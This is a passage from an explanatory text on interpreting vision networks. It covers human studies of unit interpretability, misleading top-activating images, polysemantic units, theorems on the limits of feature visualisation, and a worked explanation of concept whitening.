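The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly a difference in similarity turns into confidence, and the researchers set it using human scores for 5% of the units in the 2023 study. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.2 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.3 and 0.4. The two differences are 0.4 and −0.1, so the bracket is 0.5. If $\alpha$ were 4, $p$ would be $\sigma(2)$, or about 0.88. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of photographs.

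The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Chance variation in the human answers would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then took the untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with the highest and lowest scores and ran the experiment on them with 236 new people. As predicted, the participants did better than average on the high-scoring units and worse on the low-scoring ones.

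This made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54), a more discouraging result than the comparison of nine networks had produced.

The network's activations determine which images go into the test, but the score depends only on how similar those images look. If the score predicts human accuracy almost as well as the data allow, people may also be solving the task largely by judging visual similarity, which they can do without forming any correct idea of what the unit detects.

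ResNet-50's units scored above 50% on average even before training, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The average rose to about 93% after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that simple detectors of colours and shapes appear first and that more complex ones later replace them. A high score may therefore mean only that a unit responds to something easy to see, such as the colour blue.

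### Features of sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders partly in the hope of getting features with one meaning each, whose responses should be easier for people to predict. There is little evidence of this benefit in image networks. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in Machine Interpretability Score between a layer's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

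Colin and colleagues ran the largest of the recent human studies, with 377 participants whose answers passed the quality checks. They compared six vision transformers, using features that mattered to each network's classifications. Participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, heatmaps of where the feature was active in each, and a synthetic image. Some then described the feature in writing. Others clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a single new photograph, so they could not answer by ruling out a second one.

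The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new photograph. A click at a point with average activation scores 0.5, and a click at the most active point scores 1. Suppose a feature is active in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are below the average. A click on a pixel more active than 90% of the others scores 0.75, because it is halfway from the average to the top of the ranking. A click on a pixel more active than 40% of the others scores 0.25, because it is halfway from the average to the bottom.

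The median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, on a scale where 50 represents chance, defined as a click at average activation. It was lower for all four foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on very large collections: 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2. People could evidently predict a good deal about where these features were active, but the panels may explain only part of this success. The occlusion experiment suggests that someone who had seen no panel might well score above 50 by clicking on the main object. The heatmaps are also estimates, although a second method of making them gave broadly the same order of networks.

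Across only six networks, those whose features were active in small, well-defined areas had higher scores, with a correlation of 0.91. The 2023 study, however, had found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a compact area gives people something definite to click on, while choosing between whole photographs doesn't require them to locate anything.

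People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, rating their confidence 3.68 out of 5 on average. But DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, asked people for a more detailed prediction of how active a feature would be in each part of an image. Their survey had only 16 participants and two features, one for branches and one for water. Most participants identified both concepts but found the activations harder to predict. The average correlation between their predictions and the true values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model that read descriptions of the image patches without seeing the images reached 0.66 and 0.88.

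The researchers then used the language model on 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. No combination had an average correlation above 0.43. Some of the errors may come from the descriptions, which were often generic, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that people would find the features equally hard to predict.

Features can also be evaluated by how alike their top images are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures this with a "monosemanticity score" and compares it with human judgements in 1,000 questions. When asked which of two sets of top images was more alike, people agreed with the score 55.7% of the time if the sets had nearly equal scores, and 93.5% of the time if the scores were far apart. The score therefore reflects how uniform a set looks to people. But Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation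 between the score and the language model's success at predicting activations across the 27 combinations, so a set that looks uniform may still be a poor guide to how the feature will respond to other images.

All these tasks concern a unit's activation, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing how the rest of the network uses the unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats practical usefulness separately, as how much an explanation increases people's chance of fixing a network's error. For instance, someone who can predict that a unit will respond to a watermark still has to find out whether the watermark caused the wrong answer.

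## What do the strongest responses leave out?

Two units can have the same top images and still behave very differently. For example, both might give activations of 9, 8.5 and 8 to the three airplane photographs in a collection. The first unit gives every other photograph about 0, while the second gives hospital beds between 6 and 7 and the rest about 0. Anyone who saw only the top three images would call both of them airplane units.

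If the collection contains 50 hospital beds with an average activation of 6.5, the activations for beds add up to 325 and those for airplanes to 25.5. In a layer like ResNet-18's last one, where class scores are weighted sums of activations, most of the second unit's total contribution across the collection would come from beds. Adding the weakest images to the panels wouldn't distinguish the units, because both have activations of about 0 for thousands of photographs. A fourth top image would show the difference here, but not if the collection had more airplanes.

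### A butterfly unit that ignores some butterflies

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found a real unit whose top images were misleading in a similar way. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and studied the 721,536 it classified correctly. Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared a theme. Gale and colleagues used a similar measure, precision, the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belongs to a single ImageNet class.

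One unit had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images were Monarch butterflies. But the collection had 1,241 Monarchs, so the top 60 included fewer than 5% of them. The others had activations throughout the rest of the range, including 72 (5.8% of all Monarchs) with an activation of zero. The average activation for Monarchs was 39.2, compared with a maximum of 95.

To take the missing butterflies into account, Gale and colleagues chose the best possible threshold for the unit and calculated

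$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

Recall is the share of Monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other photographs below it. The butterfly unit's score of 0.82 is quite good, corresponding to a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 85.6% for VGG-16's airplane unit. Yet about 99% of the photographs above the threshold did not show a Monarch.

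Gale and colleagues treat these false alarms as evidence against calling the unit a detector, but the false alarms mostly reflect how rare Monarchs are. Only about one photograph in 580 shows a Monarch. If a unit responded to every Monarch and to just 1% of the other photographs, about 85% of its responses would still be false alarms. The 72 Monarchs with zero activation are better evidence, because the share of Monarchs that the unit misses doesn't depend on how many other photographs the collection contains. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

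None of the 5,210 hidden units examined completely separated one class from all the others. The unit that came closest responded to Monarch butterflies with a precision of 0.97, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did. Three units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that earlier researchers had matched to buses all had precisions below 0.75, and one of them had a precision of zero.

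### Units with several meanings

Polysemantic units respond to several unrelated things, unlike monosemantic units, which respond to only one. A common explanation is that a layer has to represent more concepts than it has units, so some concepts share a unit.

The second toy unit has a close counterpart in ResNet-50. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes channel 136, which responds most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that describe only the top images miss the dogs. Another channel responds to birds across its whole activation range, but to different kinds at different levels, so a change in the images at lower activations doesn't necessarily mean that a unit responds to unrelated things.

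La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for such changes by dividing each unit's activations into five ranges and searching for the combination of three concepts that best matched the active image regions in each range. For one ResNet-18 unit, different ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks. When they inspected 128 units by hand, about 85% had unrelated meanings somewhere in the five ranges. Earlier researchers, who considered only the highest activations, had put the figure at 31%.

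La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. The weakest activations are also hard to interpret. In ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest activation ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", and similar labels appeared in untrained networks. If some of these labels were counted as extra meanings, the 85% figure is too high. But almost none of the upper three ranges had vague labels, so weak, meaningless activations can't explain cases like a unit that responds to both windmills and closets.

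Researchers still use top images to decide whether a unit is polysemantic. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to test whether a single visual feature explains a unit's top 20 images out of 50,000, given those images and maps of where the unit was active. If the collection contained 20 strongly activating airplane images, both toy units would pass as monosemantic.

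This may be more of a problem in some networks than in others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain ordinary neurons in language models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and concluded that descriptions in terms of neurons are sometimes interpretable. But even when only a few neurons matter to an answer, each of them can still have several meanings.

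Bağcı and colleagues try to separate a unit's meanings with DUNE, the splitting algorithm described earlier. DUNE collects many "activation instances" for each unit. Each instance is one location in a feature map or one patch in a vision transformer, so a single image can supply several.

The second toy unit shows how the splitting works. Let $p$, $q$ and $r$ be earlier units that detect wings, bed frames and white surfaces, and let the toy unit compute $2p + q + r$. On an airplane, with $p = 4$, $q = 0$ and $r = 1$, the contributions are 8, 0 and 1, which add up to 9. On a bed, with $p = 0$, $q = 5.5$ and $r = 1$, they are 0, 5.5 and 1, which add up to 6.5. DUNE therefore groups airplanes separately from beds. It gives the wing weight to one new unit and the bed-frame weight to the other, and it can divide the weight for white surfaces equally:

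$$u_1 = 2p + 0.5r, \qquad u_2 = q + 0.5r.$$

The airplane now gives 8.5 and 0.5, and the bed gives 0.5 and 6, so the totals are still 9 and 6.5.

When Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to the image model DINOv2, a score for the similarity of each unit's top images rose from 36.2 to 64.9. A score for how well a single concept predicted a unit's activation over the whole collection rose from 10.5 to 34.1. The second score is more convincing because it includes weaker activations, and 34.1 was the highest of any method compared. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas most of the sparse autoencoders lowered it to between 78% and 83%.

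However, DUNE can only separate meanings that occur among the instances it collects, and it collects the strongest. If three airplane photographs supply the 60 strongest instances, 20 each, those 60 include no beds. Collecting more instances adds weaker activations, but someone still has to decide where to stop.

### What a maximum and a minimum can't determine

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what anyone could conclude about a unit from its strongest and weakest responses, even after a perfect search. They treat the unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into an activation between 0 and 1. The image consists of $d$ numbers, each also between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation provides four things, namely the images with the lowest and highest activations and the activations themselves:

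$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\, x_{\max},\, f_{\min},\, f_{\max}).$$

A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses these four things to guess the unit's activation for every other image. It could be a computer program or a person's judgement. $\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty$ is the decoder's largest error over all possible images.

Proposition 1 establishes that there is a decoder for which, whatever the function,

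$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f)) \rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This decoder always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum, without using the images themselves. For the toy units, whose activations run from 0 to 9, it would predict 4.5 for every photograph and never be wrong by more than 4.5.

Theorem 1 establishes that, for several broad classes of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. Take any decoder $D$ and any function $f$ in one of these classes. The same class contains another function $f'$ with exactly the same visualisation, $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$, for which

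$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f')) \rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

Simple functions are enough for the proof. Consider an image with one pixel, and a unit whose activation has a minimum of 0 when the pixel is 0 and a maximum of 9 when the pixel is 1. The activation might stay at 0 until the pixel reaches 0.5 and then rise steadily to 9, or it might rise steadily to 9 by 0.5 and stay there. Both functions fit the known minimum and maximum, but when the pixel is 0.5, one gives 0 and the other gives 9. Any guess at the activation for that image is therefore wrong by at least 4.5 for one of them.

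A second theorem concerns the easier task of deciding whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The toy units show why this can also be impossible. They have the same strongest and weakest images, but a hospital bed's activation is closer to the minimum for the first unit and closer to the maximum for the second.

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether knowing more about the function in advance would help. Their results for ten classes of functions follow, ordered roughly from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

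| Class of function | What we know in advance | Can we predict its value, even approximately? | Can we tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | Nothing | No | No |
| Neural network | It is a neural network | No | No |
| Trained neural network | It has the lowest possible average error on some data | No | No |
| Lipschitz | Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
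| Piecewise affine | It consists of flat or evenly sloping pieces | No | No |
| Monotonic | It never falls as inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| Convex | It never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine, several inputs | It is a weighted sum plus a constant | No | No |
| Affine, one input | It is a straight line | Yes | Yes |
| Constant | It always has the same value | Yes | Yes |

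"No" means there is no guarantee, so a prediction may still happen to be right. For convex functions, the extra knowledge might reduce the guaranteed error, but never below a quarter of the range.

The result for weighted sums may seem surprising, since they are so simple. For an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the functions $f(x) = 9x_1$ and $f'(x) = 9 - 9x_2$ both give 0 when the pixels are (0, 1) and 9 when they are (1, 0), so these two images can serve as the minimum and maximum for both functions. But when both pixels are 1, $f$ gives 9 and $f'$ gives 0.

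This ambiguity arises because each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that if the search drops these limits or adds a suitable penalty, the best image for a weighted sum can reveal the sum's weights. Erhan and colleagues' limit on the image's norm can reveal the weights of a simple first-layer unit in the same way. Deeper units are not weighted sums of pixels, so this method cannot recover them.

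### A test of synthetic images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a network processes synthetic images the same way as photographs. They examined units in the last layer of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class. If a synthetic image for the "airliner" unit explains how the network recognises real airliners, that image and photographs of airliners should activate similar units in earlier layers.

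For each layer, the researchers calculated how closely the rankings of activations agreed for two images. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and synthetic images with photographs of the class they were supposed to represent. If these similarities are $s_{\text{same}}$, $s_{\text{different}}$ and $s_{\text{synthetic}}$, the layer's score is

$$\frac{s_{\text{synthetic}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}.$$

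For example, similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32 give a score of 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. A score of 1 means synthetic airliners are as similar to real airliners as real airliners are to each other, and a score of 0 means they are no more similar to real airliners than photographs of other things are.

The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural ones. They tested only ten classes in one network, and comparing whole layers also picks up differences that may not matter to the unit, such as the background. Still, a good synthetic picture of an airliner should activate the same detectors of wings and other parts as a photograph does. The unfamiliar look of synthetic images doesn't seem to fully explain the low scores either. In most layers,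 photographs from a collection with none of ImageNet's classes were much more similar to others of their own class than synthetic images were to real ones.

Natural top images pass this test by definition, because the network processes them as the photographs they are, but they can still be an unreliable guide to the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects grass but whose picture shows realistic cows on grass. The picture would pass the test even though it suggests the wrong concept.

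The theoretical argument also extends to natural top images. Two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those points. A panel of nine photographs gives more information than a single maximum, but not enough to rule out something like the hospital beds. Geirhos and colleagues show that someone with access to a network can alter its synthetic images while leaving its behaviour on ordinary photographs essentially the same, and they note that natural top images can be manipulated too.

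### Does the worst case matter in practice?

The theorems show that for every unit someone interprets correctly, there could be another unit with the same visualisation that the same person would get wrong. They don't show that top images usually mislead people, because training may rarely produce that other unit. People in the experiments described earlier predicted many activations better than chance, which is compatible with the theorems but suggests that real units are more predictable than arbitrary functions.

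Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed only the worst case. They reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them. Finding out would require a much better theory of what training produces. Units like the ResNet-50 channel that responds to both skiing and dogs show that misleading top images occur in practice, but a few examples can't establish how common such images are.

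If simple functions are easier to infer from a maximum, people should find simpler units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units by starting from a natural image that strongly activated the unit and changing it step by step to increase the activation. For simpler units, the best direction of change should stay much the same between steps. People tended to understand units better when the direction turned less in the first steps (correlation −0.36). But a second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, had no relationship with people's scores (0.02). The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

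They still consider feature visualisation useful. They advise using it for exploration, not confirmation, and combining it with other methods, such as examining photographs from a dataset. If the nine images that most activate a unit all show airplanes, that is a good reason to suspect that the unit responds to airplanes, which is easy to test on other photographs.

### Looking at the whole range

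One way to test such a hypothesis is to look at images from the rest of the unit's range. A single photograph with an activation between 6 and 7 would distinguish the two toy units.

The weaker responses also matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng removed each channel of ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how accuracy and a finer measure of error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 0.258% of its total effect. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, the top 10% for 31.4%, and the top half for 77.5%. Each of the top 15 mattered almost nine times as much as the average photograph, but their combined share was small because they made up just 0.03% of the collection.

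Units can look much less coherent in images further down their activation ranking. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a tool for labelling units automatically, reports that its labels fitted images from the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed rather different things. Colours remained more consistent than complex concepts.

This may happen partly because the collection runs out of suitable images. If only 50 of 50,000 photographs show airliners, they make up 0.1% of the collection, so even a perfect airliner detector would have 450 images of other things in its top 1%. To find out whether the unit responds to those things, we need their activations as well as their ranks.

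It therefore makes sense to choose images at equal steps of activation. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared this with choosing points so that equal numbers of observations lay between them. Equal steps produced more informative pictures, because most activations are at or near zero and the other method chose too many points there. With steps of 1, the second toy unit would have beds between 6 and 7, while the first would have nothing there. The number of images in each step also matters, because the highest steps may contain only a few.

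If different concepts produce clearly different activations, each concept can have its own range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) does this for language models by calculating the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's activations for each concept. If a neuron's activations for beds have a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the range within two standard deviations is 6.1 to 6.9. An activation of 6.4 suggests a bed, while 8.5 does not. This doesn't work as well when the ranges overlap.

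The weakest responses are useful for describing some units but not others. After a ReLU, many images may share the lowest activation, zero. AlexNet's butterfly unit had zero activation for almost 597,000 photographs, so choosing nine of them as the "weakest" would be arbitrary. Many neurons in the visual cortex, by contrast, fire at a steady rate that particular images can suppress. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) therefore describes neurons in monkeys by both their strongest and weakest responses, using a computer model of each neuron to predict its responses to 1.2 million photographs.

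Oikarinen and Weng used the whole range to describe units as weighted sums of concepts. For a unit like the second toy one, the predicted activation might be

$$\hat{a}(x) = 8.5\,P(\text{airplane} \mid x) + 6.5\,P(\text{hospital bed} \mid x),$$

where each $P$ is the estimated probability that the photograph contains the concept. For channels near the end of ResNet-50, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations on new photographs. The best of three earlier methods, which concentrated on high activations, reached 0.19. Part of the improvement may come from allowing several concepts instead of one, and even 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

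Samples from a unit's whole range of activations can reveal a second meaning, but they can't show how the unit will respond to every possible image. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either moving away from activation maximisation or building networks with more structure known in advance. Concept whitening also changes the network, but a whitened axis still depends on the pixels through many layers, so its top images can't show how it will respond to every other image either.

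## How does concept whitening tie an axis to a named concept?

Studying a unit through its top images means starting with the unit and looking for a concept that matches it. Researchers can also start with the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular way of doing this, called TCAV. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for examples of a concept, such as stripes, from its activations for random images. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score for a class, such as "zebra", is the share of zebra photographs for which a small step along this vector would raise the network's score for "zebra".

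TCAV leaves the network unchanged, and Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 example images. But any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so they typically repeat the fitting 500 times and discard a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

Chen and colleagues object that a vector fitted after training can represent a concept well only if the latent space separates different concepts, which ordinary training does not ensure. They developed concept whitening to reshape the latent space during training.

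### How unrelated concepts can look alike

Suppose a layer has two units and the main dataset has eight photographs. A photograph of an airplane gives the activations (13, 11), and a photograph of a bed gives (11, 13). Two other photographs give (7, 9) and (9, 7), and the remaining four give (10, 10). Suppose there are also example images of each concept, with average activations of (13, 11) for airplanes and (11, 13) for beds.

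The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is their cosine:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For airplanes and beds it is (13 × 11 + 11 × 13)/290, or about 0.99, so they look like almost the same concept. The value is this high mainly because all eight photographs lie far from zero in roughly the same direction.

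Subtracting the average activations, (10, 10), moves the airplanes to (3, 1) and the beds to (1, 3), and the cosine between them falls to 0.6. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an off-centre latent space is fairly easy to correct this way. A classifier with a constant term can also allow for the offset.

The remaining similarity is harder to remove. It comes from the tendency of the two units to rise and fall together, which the covariance matrix describes:

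$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unit has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. If we plot the eight photographs, they form a cloud stretched along the diagonal, with a variance of 4 along it and 1 across it. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each unit's average and divide by its standard deviation. Here such a layer would divide both units by 1.58, so the cosine would still be 0.6.

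Chen and colleagues argue that vectors for unrelated concepts can therefore look alike in an ordinary network, and in ResNet-18 they found an average cosine of about 0.74 between images of different concepts. The argument is weaker against concept vectors that come from a classifier, because a classifier can compensate for the stretching. For example, a linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies a concept's centred average by $\Sigma^{-1}$. This gives the vector (1.5, −0.5) for airplanes and (−0.5, 1.5) for beds. Along the airplane vector, the average airplane scores 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 4 and the average bed scores 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0, so the vector separates them well.

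But the cosine between these two vectors is −0.6, which would suggest that airplanes and beds are near opposites. The airplane vector also no longer points towards the airplanes, at (3, 1). Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found similar mismatches in real networks. They added artificial features to images, such as timestamps on photographs of skin, and compared concept vectors with the actual change in activations that the feature caused. Vectors taken from classifiers separated the examples better, but the difference between the average activations with and without the feature matched the actual change more closely in every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and on all three datasets.

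In the two-unit example, the difference between averages gives vectors with a cosine of 0.6, while the linear discriminant gives vectors with a cosine of −0.6. Someone comparing the concepts could reach opposite conclusions depending on how they fitted the vectors.

### Whitening the activations

Concept whitening needs a main dataset, whose labels the network learns to predict, and a set of example images for each concept. The examples can come from a different collection, so nobody has to label the concepts in the main dataset. Chen and colleagues used Places365, a collection of labelled scenes, as the main dataset, and took their concepts from MS COCO, a collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. They cropped each object out of its photograph, so the examples of "airplane" were rectangles containing airplanes.

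The layer begins by whitening the activations. If $z$ is the list of activations for an image and $\mu$ is the average over the data, the whitened activations are

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad \text{where } W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}.$$

Many matrices satisfy this condition. Concept whitening uses one known as the ZCA matrix,

$$W = D \Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top.$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions along which the data vary without correlation, and $\Lambda$ contains the variances along them. Multiplying by $D^\top$ turns the data so that these directions become the axes, $\Lambda^{-1/2}$ divides each by its standard deviation, and $D$ turns the data back. In the example, this halves distances along the diagonal and leaves distances across it unchanged:

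$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The average airplane moves from (3, 1) to (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1, −0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1), which is (2, 0). The average bed moves from (1, 3) to (0, 2), and the cosine between the two falls from 0.6 to 0. Of the other six photographs, one moves to (−2, 0), one to (0, −2) and four to (0, 0). Over all eight, each axis now has a variance of (4 + 4)/8 = 1, and the covariance between the axes is 0.

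After whitening, the covariance matrix is the identity matrix, $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by its inverse changes nothing, so the linear discriminant and the difference between averages now point in the same direction for each concept.

An exact calculation of $W$ is slow on the processors that usually train networks. Chen and colleagues borrowed a faster approximation from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, who wanted to use whitening to speed up training and had no interest in named concepts. The method first divides $\Sigma$ by its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, to get $\Sigma_N$. It then starts with $P_0 = I$ and repeats

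$$P_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(3P_{k-1} - P_{k-1}^3 \Sigma_N\right).$$

After $T$ rounds, it sets $W$ to $P_T$ divided by the square root of the trace. In the example, the cosine between airplanes and beds is still 0.2 after two rounds but practically 0 after five. Directions with little variance take longest, so a fixed number of rounds may leave some of them only partly whitened. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because small batches of images give unreliable estimates of those directions.

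### Turning the axes towards the concepts

In the example, whitening happened to put the two concepts on the axes, partly because the ZCA matrix includes the final turn back. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that the ZCA matrix keeps the data closer to their original values than any other whitening matrix does. The paper also describes PCA whitening, which leaves out the final turn and would have put the average airplane at (1.41, −1.41) and the average bed at (1.41, 1.41). The cosine would still be 0, but airplanes and beds would on average score equally on the first axis, so its top images could easily include both.

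Turning everything by 45 degrees moves these averages to (2, 0) and (0, 2). This doesn't undo the whitening. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiplying by such a matrix rotates or reflects the data without changing any lengths or angles. As $W \Sigma W^\top = I$, the covariance after whitening and rotation is

$$Q^\top W \Sigma W^\top Q = Q^\top Q = I.$$

Whitened data has the same spread in every direction, so it stays uncorrelated along perpendicular axes however we rotate them. Rotating the data before whitening would usually change its correlations. Concept whitening uses this freedom to choose a rotation that matches axes to concepts.

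If $q_j$ is column $j$ of $Q$, it gives the direction of axis $j$ in the whitened space. Suppose there are $k$ concepts, and concept $j$ has $n_j$ example images with activations $z_i^{(j)}$. The aim is to find

$$\max_Q \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{i=1}^{n_j} q_j^\top W\left(z_i^{(j)} - \mu\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I.$$

The inner sum, divided by $n_j$, is the average score of a concept's examples on that concept's own axis. In our example, the two averages after PCA whitening are 1.41 each, for a total of 2.83. The 45-degree rotation raises them to 2 each, for a total of 4. Without the constraint there would be no maximum, because making $q_j$ longer would always raise the total.

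There are usually far fewer concepts than axes. With three concepts and 512 axes, the other 509 axes have no assigned meaning and only have to stay perpendicular to the first three and to each other.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a type of problem that is generally intractable to solve exactly, so they improve $Q$ in small steps. In its simplest form, however, the problem has an exact solution. If $M$ is a matrix whose first columns are the concepts' whitened averages and whose remaining columns are zeros, the total score is the sum of the products of matching entries in $Q$ and $M$. *Unsupervised Manifold Alignment with Joint Multidimensional Scaling* (2022) includes a short proof that $UV^\top$ maximises such a sum among orthogonal matrices, where $M = U \Lambda V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition. (This $\Lambda$ contains the singular values of $M$, not the variances.)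 The task is a case of the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which also arises when *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) rotates whitened data to match a set of targets.

Small steps still make sense during training, because the network keeps changing and each batch contains only some of the examples. The exact solution also no longer applies if a concept's score involves a maximum over parts of an image, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

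An ordinary gradient step would break the constraint. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss, which here is minus the total score, concept whitening instead uses an update called the Cayley transform:

$$Q_{t+1} = \left(I + \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I - \tfrac{\eta}{2}A\right)Q_t, \qquad A = GQ_t^\top - Q_t G^\top.$$

Swapping the rows and columns of $A$ reverses all its signs, and for any such matrix the update turns one orthogonal matrix into another. For the example after PCA whitening, with $Q_0 = I$,

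$$G = \begin{pmatrix} -1.41 & -1.41 \\ 1.41 & -1.41 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2.83 \\ 2.83 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the update turns the axes by 31.6 of the 45 degrees needed, and each concept's average score rises from 1.41 to 1.95. An ordinary gradient step of the same size would have stretched both axes to a length of 1.31, so the data would no longer have unit variance. The best step size varies, so each update includes a search for it, following the method in *A Feasible Method for Optimization with Orthogonality Constraints* (Wen and Yin, 2013).

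The update can also stall at a suboptimal $Q$, since $A$ is zero at several rotations. Chen and colleagues expect that at most of these, some small turn would still improve the score, and they rely on the randomness of the batches to move $Q$ away from them.

### Training the network and the rotation in turn

Concept whitening alternates between classifying images and aligning axes. For most batches, the network trains on the main dataset in the usual way, with the rotation held fixed. If $\Phi$ is the part of the network before the layer, with weights $\theta$, and $g$ is the part after it, with weights $\omega$, this step reduces the average classification error $\ell$ over the $n$ images in the batch:

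$$\min_{\theta,\, \omega}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\Big(g\big(Q^\top W(\Phi(x_i) - \mu)\big),\, y_i\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for image $x_i$. The layer recomputes $\mu$ and $W$ from each batch and keeps running averages of both for use after training.

After every 20th batch, the procedure holds the network's weights fixed and updates the rotation. It draws a batch of examples for each concept, calculates their average whitened activations, and combines the resulting gradient with earlier ones to smooth out random differences between batches. It then makes one Cayley update. Chen and colleagues report that this usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 matrix inversions, and that it doesn't noticeably slow training.

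The concept examples therefore affect the network's weights only indirectly, by determining how the axes turn. The weights then adapt to the new axes while the network learns to classify scenes. If detecting airplanes doesn't help with that task, nothing in the procedure forces the network to develop an airplane detector. The "airplane" axis will point in whichever available direction gives airplanes the highest average score. This helps explain why the top images on that axis in the 2nd layer of ResNet-18 showed pale objects on blue backgrounds.

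Concept whitening can replace a batch normalisation layer in a trained network, because it also gives every axis an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The network therefore doesn't need to be trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues made this replacement in several standard networks and trained each for one more pass through the main dataset, after which accuracy was within one percentage point of the original.

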